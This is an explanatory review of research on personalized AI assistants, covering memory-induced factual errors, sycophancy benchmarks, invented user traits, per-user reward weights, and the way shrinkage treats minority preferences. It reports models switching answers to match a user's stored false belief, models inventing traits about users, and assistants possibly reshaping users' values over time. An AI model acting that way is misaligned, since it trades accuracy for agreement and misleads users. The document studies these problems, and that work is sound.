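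The factual questions are deliberately confusing. For each user, the researchers searched for questions that resembled the user's past conversations but couldn't be answered from them. A user who had often discussed a certain film, for example, might get a question about where its director was born.

The researchers tested three small open models with four ways of supplying the history, one that retrieves relevant passages and three that rely on summaries or profiles. Averaged over the twelve combinations, the personalized models answered 36% of the personal questions correctly and only 24% of the factual ones. The main comparison doesn't include the same models without any history. But when the researchers removed the effect of personalization, accuracy on the factual questions rose to about 79%, so most of the facts were evidently already stored in the models. With the retrieval method,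 accuracy also fell steadily as the prompt included more of the history.

Ordinary users should expect a much lower error rate than this. The researchers chose confusing questions, and their prompts told the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history" even when the history didn't contain the answer. Some of the errors may therefore have come from following that instruction, not from a change in what the model knows.

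### Do profiles and facts overlap inside the model?

Sun and colleagues explain the errors geometrically. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, or vector. Let $h$ be this vector for a question alone and $h'$ the vector when the prompt also includes the user's history. The shift that the history causes is

$$v_u = h' - h$$

Suppose that a direction $v_f$ in the same space carries the relevant fact. The amount of $h'$ along that direction is

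$$h' \cdot v_f = h \cdot v_f + v_u \cdot v_f$$

If the shift is at right angles to the factual direction, the last term is zero and the factual component doesn't change. In two dimensions, let $v_f = (1, 0)$ and $h = (1, 0)$. A shift of $(0, 3)$ is large, but it leaves the factual component at 1. A shift of $(-2, 3)$ changes it to −1, which could reverse the answer.

To test this account, the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same factual questions with and without the history. They averaged the model's final-layer vectors over each answer and measured how similar the two averages were. The similarity was significantly lower when the personalized answer was wrong than when it was right ($p < 0.001$).

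This fits the theory but doesn't establish it. Wrong answers usually contain different words from right ones, so their vectors would differ whatever caused the mistake. The comparison also doesn't measure the angle between $v_u$ and a factual direction. The layer-by-layer results are better evidence. When the history led to an error, it made the correct answer less probable mainly in the middle and late layers. It made the correct answer more probable in the late layers on questions that needed the history. Personalization and factual recall therefore seem to affect the same part of the network, though they could still use separate directions within it.

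*OP-Bench* (2026) suggests a simpler mechanism. It found that models give more attention (the weight placed on each piece of text when computing the next word) to retrieved memories than to the user's question, even after correcting for length. A model could then make mistakes because the history distracts it, even if stored facts and preferences don't overlap.

### Detecting and removing the shift

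Sun and colleagues also built a repair called FPPS, for factuality-preserving personalized steering. It first finds the layer where the history most changes the probability of the correct answer. At that layer, a simple classifier estimates the risk that personalization is interfering with a fact:

$$\hat p = \sigma(W h' + b)$$

The researchers trained the classifier's parameters $W$ and $b$ on factual questions that the model got wrong because of the history and personal questions that it could answer only with the history.

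The repair has three versions. The hard version subtracts $v_u$ whenever $\hat p$ exceeds a threshold, which restores the vector the model would have had without the user's information. The soft version keeps the user's information but adjusts the vector to

$$h' + \gamma(\hat p - 0.5)\,s_f$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength and $s_f$ points from typical activity on personal questions toward typical activity on factual ones. A high estimated risk pushes the model toward factual recall, and a low one pushes it toward the user's history. The mixed version uses soft steering below the threshold and full removal above it. The table averages the results over the same twelve combinations.

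| System | Personal questions correct | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized, no repair | 36.0% | 24.3% |
| Soft steering | 36.0% | 28.7% |
| Hard removal | 30.6% | 79.4% |
| Mixed | 34.7% | 78.9% |

The mixed version recovers most of the factual accuracy with little harm to the personal answers. This is useful for developers who can access a model's internal activity. But it mainly shows that a system can detect which questions need the user's history and switch the history off for the others, which is the distinction the classifier was trained on.

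Soft steering comes closer to testing separability because it keeps the user's information while trying to protect the facts, but it barely helped. If values and facts occupied cleanly separable directions, a developer should be able to remove the harmful part of $v_u$ and keep the rest. B needs this when asking whether to have surgery, which involves both facts and values. PFQABench has no such questions, so it doesn't test whether a recommendation can change while the probabilities behind it stay fixed.

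### What learners pick up

A personalized assistant's mistakes matter more if its users come to believe them. Sun and colleagues simulated this with eight pairs of language models playing teacher and student. The students were small models told to act as a curious middle-school pupil. They asked the teacher about 100 factual questions they couldn't answer alone, kept asking until they were satisfied, and then took a test. Students with personalized teachers were 10.5% less accurate on average than students with standard teachers ($p = 0.016$).

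The two groups of teachers had different instructions, however. The researchers told the standard teachers to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, and told the personalized ones to answer concisely from the chat history. A short answer teaches less even if nothing personal affects it. Adding the mixed repair to the personalized teachers raised the students' accuracy by 7.0%, but this doesn't isolate the effect of personalization. The repair removes the difference between the model's activity with and without the personalized prompt, and this difference may include the effect of the instruction to be concise. Giving both groups identical instructions would be easy and much more informative.

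Evidence from people is also missing. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. For some, the chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions or a summary of their survey answers, and for others it had neither. Personalization affected people's attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information, though several other changes came mainly from repeated use. The experiment didn't test whether anyone learned something false.

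### When the profile contains a false belief

User C's profile might record that C thinks surgery works half the time. If the assistant then lowers its own estimate, it is being sycophantic, meaning it puts agreement with the user ahead of accuracy.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with invented conversations in which a user expresses a plausible mistake. Three commercial memory systems extracted notes from each conversation. A model then answered a related question with the notes in its prompt, and the researchers counted how often it switched from a correct answer to the one the user's mistake implied. The science and medical questions came from standard exams. The moral questions described dilemmas on which crowdworkers strongly agreed, and the user's "mistake" was a norm that would justify the other choice. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

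| What the model had besides the question | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (asked again) | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Asking the same question again changes 1.3% of the science answers, and a false belief in memory adds only about two percentage points to that. This result is much more encouraging than PFQABench's. The science answers hardly change while the moral answers change a lot, which is roughly what separating shared knowledge from personal values should produce. The researchers count the moral changes as errors because most people reject the norm involved, but someone who thinks an assistant should apply its user's norms might count some of them as successes.

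Correct beliefs had a much larger effect on scientific answers. When the model was wrong at first and the user's stored belief was right, the model switched to the correct answer in about 40% of cases. Perhaps it changes its answer mainly on questions where its confidence is already low, which would be sensible. Users may have relevant evidence, such as an earlier operation that failed, so a developer may not want factual answers to be completely independent of the user. But the assistant should give such evidence no more weight than it deserves.

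Much of the problem came from what the memory systems recorded. Mem0 recorded mostly what the user said, so its moral results were nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view or criticized it. When the user accepted the criticism and gave up the view, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Replacing Mem0's records with a summary of both sides of the conversation cut the moral rate from 41.0% to 12.8% and the scientific rate from 4.3% to 1.3%. The summary also slightly improved the model's accuracy on a separate memory test. A personal part that stores "C thinks surgery works half the time, but the trials suggest 80%" is evidently safer than one that stores only C's opinion.

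*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects on facts. In one example, the user remembers learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks whether it is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of such questions correctly with no memory and 56% to 63% with various memory systems. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49% to between 26% and 36%. These questions have tempting wrong answers. Even without memory, 19% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers matched the user's belief. Together, the two studies suggest that a profile can easily change a model's answer when the model is uncertain but rarely does when it is confident, though the studies used different models as well as different questions.

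The most alarming figures come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 18 models failed on at least 97% of the cases designed to provoke agreement with a stored belief, and GPT-5.2, the best of the 18, failed on 59%. However, an automated search had selected these cases because they made other models fail. Each model also answered every question three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. The benchmark is good for comparing models on hard cases, but its failure rates are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

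Nearly all the user histories in these tests are invented, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative answers, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such answers aren't necessarily false, so this doesn't measure factual error directly. Some models also became more agreeable when given synthetic context. A careful test should therefore compare answers given with the user's profile, with another person's profile, and with no profile, to separate the effect of the profile's content from the effect of extra text.

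### The cost of ignoring the profile

Xiang and colleagues tested the effect of telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to be careful with memories. When a memory conflicted with evidence in the conversation, the instruction raised accuracy by 32 percentage points if the model had the full conversation. But accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points on questions that did call for personalization. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, because it usually strengthened the model's preference for the answer that the memory had suggested.

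Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they showed models only memories that closely resembled the question. The strictest filter reduced failures from sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Similarity is a poor guide to which memories a model should use, because C's false belief about surgery closely resembles a question about surgery, while B's fear of losing a month's pay doesn't resemble it at all.

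A prompt refined by trial and error worked better. It instructed models to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. It improved the balance between the two kinds of failure, although no prompt eliminated both. Such a prompt also depends on the model being able to tell a belief from a value, which is easy for "surgery rarely works" but harder for "surgery isn't worth it".

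### When the profile has nothing to do with the question

A model's factual answers can also change when the user has expressed no opinion about the facts. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (2024) found that adding a statement of the user's identity to prompts changed models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It tested Llama-2 with 31 identities, including racial and political ones. One cause was that the model sometimes mistook the user's identity for its own and answered in character.

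*The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested models on questions about emotions, such as what someone would probably feel in a given situation. It assumes the answers shouldn't depend on who is asking, but models changed their answers when they had a user's profile, and the changes varied with the user's age and gender. Further training on examples that separated personal adaptation from general reasoning reduced the bias while preserving the models' general abilities. This suggests that developers can train models to give stable answers instead of relying on correcting their answers afterwards.

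### Fine-tuning against retrieval

Storing a user's history in a small trained module keeps it out of the prompt but creates other problems. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) compared training a separate LoRA module on each user's history with retrieving relevant passages from the same history. Each method was better at a different part of personalization.

Fine-tuning captured style better than retrieval did. Deng personalized a model with stories by each of 50 authors, then measured how well it predicted the next words in other stories by the same author. With Qwen3-4B, the fine-tuned modules raised the typical probability of the correct next word by about 60%, compared with 6% for retrieval.

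Retrieval produced fewer false answers than fine-tuning when a user's history lacked the requested fact. Deng invented 50 users and asked about facts missing from their histories, such as whether a user had ever mentioned a peanut allergy. The retrieval system correctly answered no 99.0% of the time, while the fine-tuned modules did so 8.7% of the time and otherwise made up an answer.

Part of this gap came from the prompts. The retrieval system was instructed to say when a subject hadn't come up, and giving the fine-tuned models the same instruction raised their score to 53.3%. The retrieval system also too often said that a subject hadn't come up when it had. When the fact was in the history, it answered correctly only 35.3% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the fine-tuned models without the instruction.

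Deng then switched off the modules' changes to one set of weights in the later layers. The models became 33 percentage points better at recognizing missing facts but 20 points worse at recalling real ones. The same weights were apparently responsible for both recalling facts and inventing them, so a developer couldn't remove the changes to reduce invention without also losing some recall.

The advantage in style disappeared with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, while retrieval's advantage on missing facts grew. On real product ratings, the fine-tuned modules matched the user's rating 31.5% of the time, while always guessing the most common rating would have been right 59.5% of the time. Many of the modules' answers weren't in the required format. Fine-tuning may be a poor choice for now, at least with a method like Deng's.

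The experiment tested facts about the user, so it doesn't show whether either method changes a model's answers about the world. But an assistant needs both kinds of facts to advise a patient. A module trained on B's conversations might give the correct success rate for surgery and still invent an earlier operation that B never had.

Deng also looked for a way to choose between the two methods for each question. A small classifier that used only the text of the question chose better than methods based on the main model's confidence. This result supports reading FPPS as a way to sort questions. If a developer can tell from the wording which kind of memory a question needs, they may not have to inspect the model's internal activity.

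### Changing values without losing ability

VISA's test of value drift found that training on new knowledge changed a model's values. A study from October 2026 examined the reverse, whether changing a model's values leaves its abilities intact.

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a strong reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. Before this training, the model scored the harmful answer higher in none of the test pairs. Afterwards, it did so in 86% to 97% of the pairs from seven other fields, including law, careers and home safety. Its overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, started at 83.8 and fell by only 4.8 points after the financial training and 5.3 after the medical training.

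A model can evidently reverse many of its preferences and remain almost as capable as before. This is encouraging for separating knowledge from values, since the two would have declined together if they were inseparable. But the reversal may have involved more than values. The harmful answers often contained false claims, such as bad arithmetic about debt, so the model also learned to prefer some errors. Its score on the factual part of the benchmark fell by 6.6 and 7.7 points, more than its overall score did.

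The results are much less encouraging about changing one value alone. The training data covered only one field, but the change spread to all the others. Even when Puri and Prakash trained the same model on a harmless preference, for politer answers among medically sound ones, it began to prefer harmful answers in 9.5% of the test pairs. Its average margin in favour of sound answers also shrank from 37 points to 3. This may be partly because the politer answers, like the harmful ones, tended to be vaguer and more reassuring.

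Reward models with personal weights are less exposed to this problem, because fitting a new user's weights doesn't alter the shared features. But a user's preferences about one subject can still affect answers about another. If one feature represents caution in general, a user who wants fewer warnings about hiking will get a lower weight on caution, and the reward model will also favour medical answers with fewer warnings. Separate features for each subject would prevent this, but the system would need more answers from each user.

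### Truthfulness and political lean

Training for truth can also affect how a model scores political opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on four collections of true and false statements, using three sizes of an open language model for each collection. The statements covered subjects such as science, common misconceptions and everyday facts. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of collection and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size.

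The cause of the lean is unclear. The researchers found very little political content in the training data and removed what they found. They also tested whether superficial wording could explain the result, such as false and right-leaning statements both using more negatives. Wording seemed to explain it only for the collection of everyday facts, which other language models had written. The lean also varied by topic, with left-leaning statements doing better on labour unions and renewable energy and right-leaning ones doing better on taxes and the death penalty.

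The lean may already have been present in the underlying language model, and training for truth may have brought it out. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a strong correlation (0.88) between the political stances in models' training data and those the models expressed. This is suggestive, but the correlation is based on only eight policy issues and doesn't show what caused the lean in Fulay and colleagues' reward models. Some political statements also make factual claims, about the climate for instance, and a model trained to recognize truth should score those differently.

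The models that Fulay and colleagues trained were small and are now old, so current assistants may behave differently. But if the pattern persists, a shared part trained only for accuracy could give every user a politically slanted assistant. Correcting the slant in the personal part might make answers less accurate. Suppose the same reward feature raises the scores of both true statements and left-leaning ones. A conservative user who keeps choosing right-leaning answers would get a lower weight on that feature, and the reward model would become worse at distinguishing true answers from false ones for that user.

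## Whether the personal part captures stable individual values

Keeping a user's profile from distorting facts is useful only if the profile describes the user correctly. If the weights a system learns for a user capture that person's values, they should predict the person's choices better than another user's weights do, both later on and on other subjects. In several recent tests, another user's weights predicted the choices just as well.

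### Personalized models against pooled ones

PReF and the reward-feature model beat unpersonalized models in their developers' own tests. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and some simpler methods under the same conditions, using small reward models. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each model predicted correctly.

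| Data | Pooled model | Best personalized model | Worst personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 73.7 | 87.0 | 65.3 |
| PRISM | 64.5 | 62.7 | 49.1 |
| Titles of research papers | 85.0 | 85.0 | 43.6 |

Personalization clearly helped with the summaries, where ten training users had each made about 2,100 choices. It didn't help with PRISM, where people disagree about a much wider range of subjects and each training user had made about 22 choices.

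In the table, which uses all the available pairs of answers from PRISM, the pooled model leads PReF by less than two percentage points. Rezk and colleagues' main PRISM result looks less favorable to personalization, with 77.9% for the pooled model and between 52.8% and 74.3% for the others. However, it used only one pair from each of 139 people, so sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points.

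The tie on research papers is little evidence about taste. The task was to choose between a paper's real title and that of another paper on a similar subject, so a model could do well by matching titles to topics.

Rezk and colleagues also used the reward models to steer a language model as it wrote new titles. One version of LoRe scored its own steered titles above unsteered ones 96% of the time. But with the largest language model, steering lowered the titles' word overlap with the researchers' real ones from 45.5 to 41.1 out of 100. Evidently, a reward model can score its own steered output much higher even when personalization hasn't improved.

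Putting examples of a researcher's past preferences in the prompt scored 48.9, higher than any reward model. This suggests that a person's history contains useful information, although titles from another researcher in the same field might have helped as much.

### Swapping one user's parameters for another's

A personalized model can beat a pooled one for reasons unrelated to individuals, such as a better shared part. A sharper test keeps the whole system the same and changes only whose parameters it uses. Let $A(i,j)$ be the share of user $i$'s choices that the system predicts correctly with user $j$'s parameters, counting only choices that nobody used for fitting. The average advantage of having one's own parameters is

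$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[A(i,i) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}A(i,j)\right]$$

Suppose a personalized model predicts 70% of choices and a pooled model predicts 65%. If the personalized model still predicts 70% when each user's parameters are swapped with another user's, $G$ is zero and the five-point gain does not come from individual values.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and other methods on reviews from Amazon, Yelp and Google, swapping each customer's fitted parameters for someone else's. A language model wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place suited a customer, and each method picked one. The researchers scored from 0 to 1 how closely the pick matched the wording of the customer's own review. The swap changed the score by at most 0.0008.

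For comparison, VPL's picks for the Amazon customers scored 0.263, while a general AI judge that chose little better than at random scored 0.203. So nearly all the benefit of picking well came from knowing what reviews are like in general.

This is strong evidence against the fitted parameters in that system, but it doesn't rule out individual differences among the customers. The language model already had each customer's profile when it wrote the 64 explanations, so it may have personalized them before the selection began. The system also inferred preferences from word overlap with at most eight past reviews, rather than from choices people were asked to make. The way someone writes about a restaurant reveals little about their moral values.

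Eldagla and colleagues ran a similar test on real choices, many of them about value-laden subjects. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own parameters predicted that user's choices no better than a random other user's parameters did. For artificial users with deliberately opposed tastes, a user's own parameters were 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's, so the method can find large differences.

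Using more of each person's choices didn't help much. For new Community Alignment users, personal weights fitted to five choices predicted 1.2 points less accurately than the shared direction alone, and weights fitted to 50 choices were still 0.5 points less accurate. Personal weights also brought no gain for the 37 users who had each judged at least 250 pairs.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether PRISM has too little data per person by planting an artificial preference in it that half the users held and the other half opposed. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Too little data per person therefore doesn't explain the failure, at least for strong preferences.

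But they planted the preference directly in the numbers that a frozen, general-purpose reward model uses to represent each answer. If Barreto and colleagues are right that training on pooled choices leaves out whatever divides people, those numbers may not capture people's real differences, and the planted preference wouldn't reveal this omission.

### Inferring what a user wants from an answer

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize the answer a particular person would want. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best reward model, choosing the answer that followed the list 75.94% of the time on questions about lifestyle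 and personal development.

The model had no information about the user, so that figure measures how well a model can do with general good sense alone, not personalization. For example, most people who ask about a problem at work would want advice on how to raise it with their supervisor. The answers that avoided the user's list were also slightly less helpful in general, with average ratings of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the others.

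Five reward models trained for comparison, most with personalization methods, scored between 49% and 68%. The benchmark has only one question per user, so those methods lacked much of what they normally use.

When Gemini 3 Flash was given the user's list, it chose correctly at least 97.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the data aren't noisy and that reward models fail because they can't infer what users want. The answers do match the lists, but Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers from those lists, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

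Adding users' raw histories to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Having another model first turn each history into a list of likely requirements restored the lost accuracy and often raised it further, so the histories did contain some helpful information. But a requirement for one answer may reflect only a passing need. Someone who wants help with a supervisor today may never want it again, so it would be a mistake to store that request as a value.

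### Ratings that don't express a preference

Some of the difficulty may lie in the ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether people's responses express preferences before deciding how to combine or personalize them. The argument draws on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Answers that people give despite having no opinion are called non-attitudes. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

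In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive.

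The 57% is a share of cases chosen for their inconsistency, so it doesn't mean that most ratings are meaningless. PRISM's participants also scored answers from several chatbots side by side, and the greeting may have appeared beside better answers on one occasion than on another.

A second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, better shows how common the problem is. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Most ratings were fairly consistent, but a developer who fits a user's weights to a handful of them could easily be misled.

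Random errors average out as a user answers more questions. Moods and first impressions can last for a whole session, and they don't average out. Suppose people's lasting weights on detail have variance $\tau^2$, each person's weight also shifts from session to session with variance $\omega^2$, and each answer adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If a user gives $n$ answers in each of two sessions, the correlation between the two estimates, across users, is

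$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \omega^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

If $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ keep their earlier values of 0.36 and 4, and $\omega^2$ is also 0.36, the correlation is 0.21 with four answers per session and 0.47 with a hundred, and it can never exceed 0.5. Half of the apparent variation between users is temporary however many questions the developer asks in one sitting, and the only remedy is to ask again on another day.

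A consistent rating can also reflect something other than a value. When asked which answer is more helpful, two people with the same values may interpret the question differently, one looking for information and the other for emotional support. *Diverging Preferences*, a 2024 study by Michael Zhang and colleagues, traced most of the annotator disagreements it examined to unclear tasks or the style of the responses. Clearer instructions would remove some of these differences. A taste for a certain style is a real preference and worth serving, but it doesn't show how the user would weigh a month off work against a better chance of a cure.

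### Traits that models invent

A personal part stored as text has a different weakness, which is that language models fill gaps in what they know about a user. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) introduce MirageBench, a benchmark for this. They gave 12 models three facts, such as a job and a hobby, about each of 150 invented people. The models then did six tasks for each person, including writing a dating profile, choosing a birthday gift and describing the person's apartment.

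Another AI model checked 143,616 resulting claims against the facts. Depending on the model that made them, 35% to 49% of the claims relied on a stereotype or had no basis. In 95% of the 400 cases a human annotator checked, the annotator agreed with the AI judge about whether the claim was acceptable.

These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because some of the tasks require guessing, such as describing an apartment from three facts that don't mention it. The rate was 27% for the most concrete task and 59% for the most imaginative. Most of the invented details concerned traits and circumstances, though one task was to say what stresses the user most, which is closer to a question about values.

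Guesses do more harm once they enter the assistant's memory. If an assistant concludes from a rock-climbing trip that user B enjoys taking risks, it may later recommend surgery on that basis. In a small pilot over eight rounds of conversation, most models added roughly 5 to 15 inferred traits to a user's profile per round. The five models that added traits fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier guesses. These results are only suggestive, because the pilot used two invented people and the models were instructed to preserve what was already in the profile.

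OpenAI's rule that a model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred would help if models could apply it reliably. When Qwen3-8B checked its own claims, it flagged 13% as unsupported, while the independent judge flagged 49%. For now, it seems safer to let users see and correct the profile, or to store only what they have said.

### Values that change with use

Even an accurate profile can go out of date as the user's attitudes change, and using the assistant may contribute to that change. In a five-day study of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues, participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and useful, to about the same extent whether or not it was personalized. By the end, they also thought it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots.

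Some participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice when the chatbot had no personal information and when it remembered earlier sessions, but not when it had a summary of their survey answers.

The study measured attitudes to AI and to advice, not moral values. Every group used a chatbot, so there was no chatbot-free group for comparison, and some of the changes may have come from answering the same questions repeatedly. Still, an assistant's record of how its user felt about asking friends for advice might have been wrong within days.

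Ghafouri and colleagues argue that, in many areas, people have no preference until someone asks for one. If so, an assistant that asks about values also helps to create them. Akbulut and colleagues cite research raising the concern that recommender systems may shape users' preferences over time instead of adapting to them. A preference that forms in conversation can still be a person's own, since people often find out what they think by talking to a friend. But an assistant, unlike most friends, may record the preference as if it had existed before the conversation.

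The opposite danger is that a personal adviser will hold its user to the values they started with. Suppose user F has given 100 answers that average 1 on detail, and then F's true weight falls to 0. If the system counts all answers equally, its estimate will still be about 0.8 after another 25 answers. Using only the latest 25 would let the estimate catch up, but would raise the noise variance from 0.04 to 0.16. The system could delay the correction further by showing F mostly detailed answers, which would give F few chances to choose a short one.

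Krier's personal advocate is supposed to adapt as its user changes, but an adviser that adapts quickly will also adapt to changes it caused. Suppose B comes to care less about missing work after months of conversations with an assistant that kept playing down the consequences. A developer can't tell from B's choices alone whether B thought it over or was worn down. The developer could learn more by comparing users who were randomly assigned different advisers, since any difference between the groups would have come from the advice.

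### What a convincing test would measure

People who favour personal weights can reply that noisy data and weak benchmarks hide real differences. Eldagla and colleagues accept this possibility and say their results don't rule out preferences that are weaker or take another form. Their method matched only about half of users to their own tastes, even when the users were artificial.

There is also evidence that individual tastes can be learned. Revelt and Train predicted electricity customers' choices much better by using each customer's earlier choices. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hannah Rose Kirk and others in which users preferred models fine-tuned on user preference data to unpersonalized ones. The reply is reasonable, but it supports getting better data and doesn't justify a developer's trust in personal weights that predict no better than a stranger's.

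In a better test, several hundred people would judge the same pairs of answers, chosen because people disagree about them. A month later, they would judge some of the same pairs again, along with some reworded pairs and some pairs on new subjects. This second round is based on the signs of a genuine preference that Ghafouri and colleagues list, which include stability over time, consistency across wordings and the ability to predict what people do.

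The repeated pairs would also show how accurate a model could be. Suppose people make the same choice again 80% of the time. If every choice is equally uncertain, the best possible model would be right about 89% of the time, so 85% would be a very good score.

The researchers would fit each person's weights to the first session and calculate $G$ on the second. They should borrow weights from people of similar age, nationality and politics as well as from strangers, because weights that outperform a stranger's but not a similar person's may describe the person's group rather than the individual.

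The test would have to be large to detect a two-point advantage. If a person's own weights and the borrowed ones give different predictions for a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of $G$ is about 3.8 percentage points with 139 pairs. With 300 people judging 40 pairs each, it falls to about 0.4 points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person are correlated.

The researchers should also ask participants what they believe about the facts, so that a user like C, who doubts that surgery works, isn't mistaken for someone who dreads it. Finally, each participant would choose between answers written with their own weights, someone else's weights and the average weights, without knowing which was which. If D prefers the answers written with D's own weights when it comes to length and formality, but not on questions of risk or fairness, the developer has built a personal style setting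 and should describe it that way.

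## What pooling does to minority preferences

A personalized AI can miss a user's real, stable tastes because few other people share them. Partial pooling can pull such a user's weights toward the majority's, or the shared features may leave out the criterion the user cares about. A single assistant trained for everyone usually follows the majority's taste.

### Eight answers and still the wrong sign

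Take the earlier population in which 90% of people have a weight of +1 on detail and 10% have a weight of −1. User L is one of the 10%, and L's answers average exactly −1. With the same noise variance as before, 4 per answer, the shrinkage formula gives L's own answers a share of 0.265 in the estimate after four answers and 0.419 after eight. The rest comes from the population mean of 0.8:

$$0.265 \times (-1) + 0.735 \times 0.8 \approx +0.32, \qquad 0.419 \times (-1) + 0.581 \times 0.8 \approx +0.05$$

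L wants short answers, but after eight answers the system still estimates a slight preference for long ones. It estimates a preference for short ones only after the ninth.

Much of the problem comes from the prior, the distribution of weights that the system assumes before L answers anything. In a normal distribution with this mean and variance, a weight of −1 is three standard deviations below average, so only about one person in 740 would have a weight that low, when the true figure is one in ten.

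Suppose the system instead uses the fact that everyone is at +1 or −1. Before any answers, the odds are 9 to 1 that L is at +1. An average of −1 over $n$ answers is $e^{n/2}$ times as likely from someone at −1 as from someone at +1, so the odds become

$$9\,e^{-n/2}$$

After four answers, the odds that L is at +1 are 1.22 to 1, a probability of 0.55, so the estimate is $0.55 - 0.45 = +0.10$. After eight answers, the probability is 0.14, and the estimate is $0.14 - 0.86 = -0.72$.

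Even the two-group prior gives the wrong sign after four answers. The inference is still sound, because 55% of users whose first four answers average −1 belong to the majority and answered unusually by chance.

### Who gains from shrinkage

The table shows how often each method gets the sign wrong after four answers, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Method | Dissenters | Majority | Everyone |
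|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Partial pooling, normal prior | 89% | under 0.1% | 9% |
| Partial pooling, two-group prior | 54% | 2% | 7% |
| Full pooling | 100% | 0% | 10% |

Shrinkage is useful because four answers are so noisy that, without it, one user in six gets the opposite of what they want. But with the normal prior, nearly all the remaining errors fall on dissenters, and the overall result is barely better than ignoring everyone's answers. The two-group prior is better both for dissenters and overall.

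Dissenters would still do best with no pooling. After eight answers, the system gets the sign wrong for 8% of them without pooling, 26% with the two-group prior and 56% with the normal prior. A developer can limit the harm by not acting on weak estimates. When the estimate for L is only +0.10, the assistant could give a medium-length answer or ask what L prefers.

### Leaving room for unusual users

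A real developer doesn't know the groups in advance and has to learn the prior from earlier users. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests ways to do this on students played by a language model. Each student asked 24 questions and chose between two answers to each, which came from tutors with six different styles. Picking tutors at random causes some avoidable loss, and a method's score is the percentage of that loss it removes.

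With new students written from eight new profiles, learning about each student separately scored 30. Two methods that start each student from a learned population average scored 23, which suggests that the average shifted the estimates for some students in the wrong direction. However, these methods also choose tutors more randomly, which may explain part of the difference. With two other sets of students, one of the two methods scored 37 and 38, compared with 27 and 28 for learning separately, so the average helped there.

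The researchers' own system, CODuel, scored between 44 and 48 on all three sets. Its prior mixes patterns learned from earlier students with a wide distribution for students unlike any so far. After $n$ students, the wide distribution still makes up at least $20/(20+n)$ of the prior, which is 20% after 80 students and 2% after 980. CODuel uses other people's data only while doing so improves its predictions for past students. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, pooling without this check raised the avoidable loss by 13%.

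A single normal distribution did about as well as the mixture, provided the system learned its spread. Assuming that all students were alike raised the loss by 9% to 30%. So when there are many kinds of user, the exact shape of the prior may matter less than its width, though the calculation for L shows that shape matters in a lopsided population. Puech and colleagues also warn that the benefits varied between profiles, so a better average doesn't mean that every kind of student gained.

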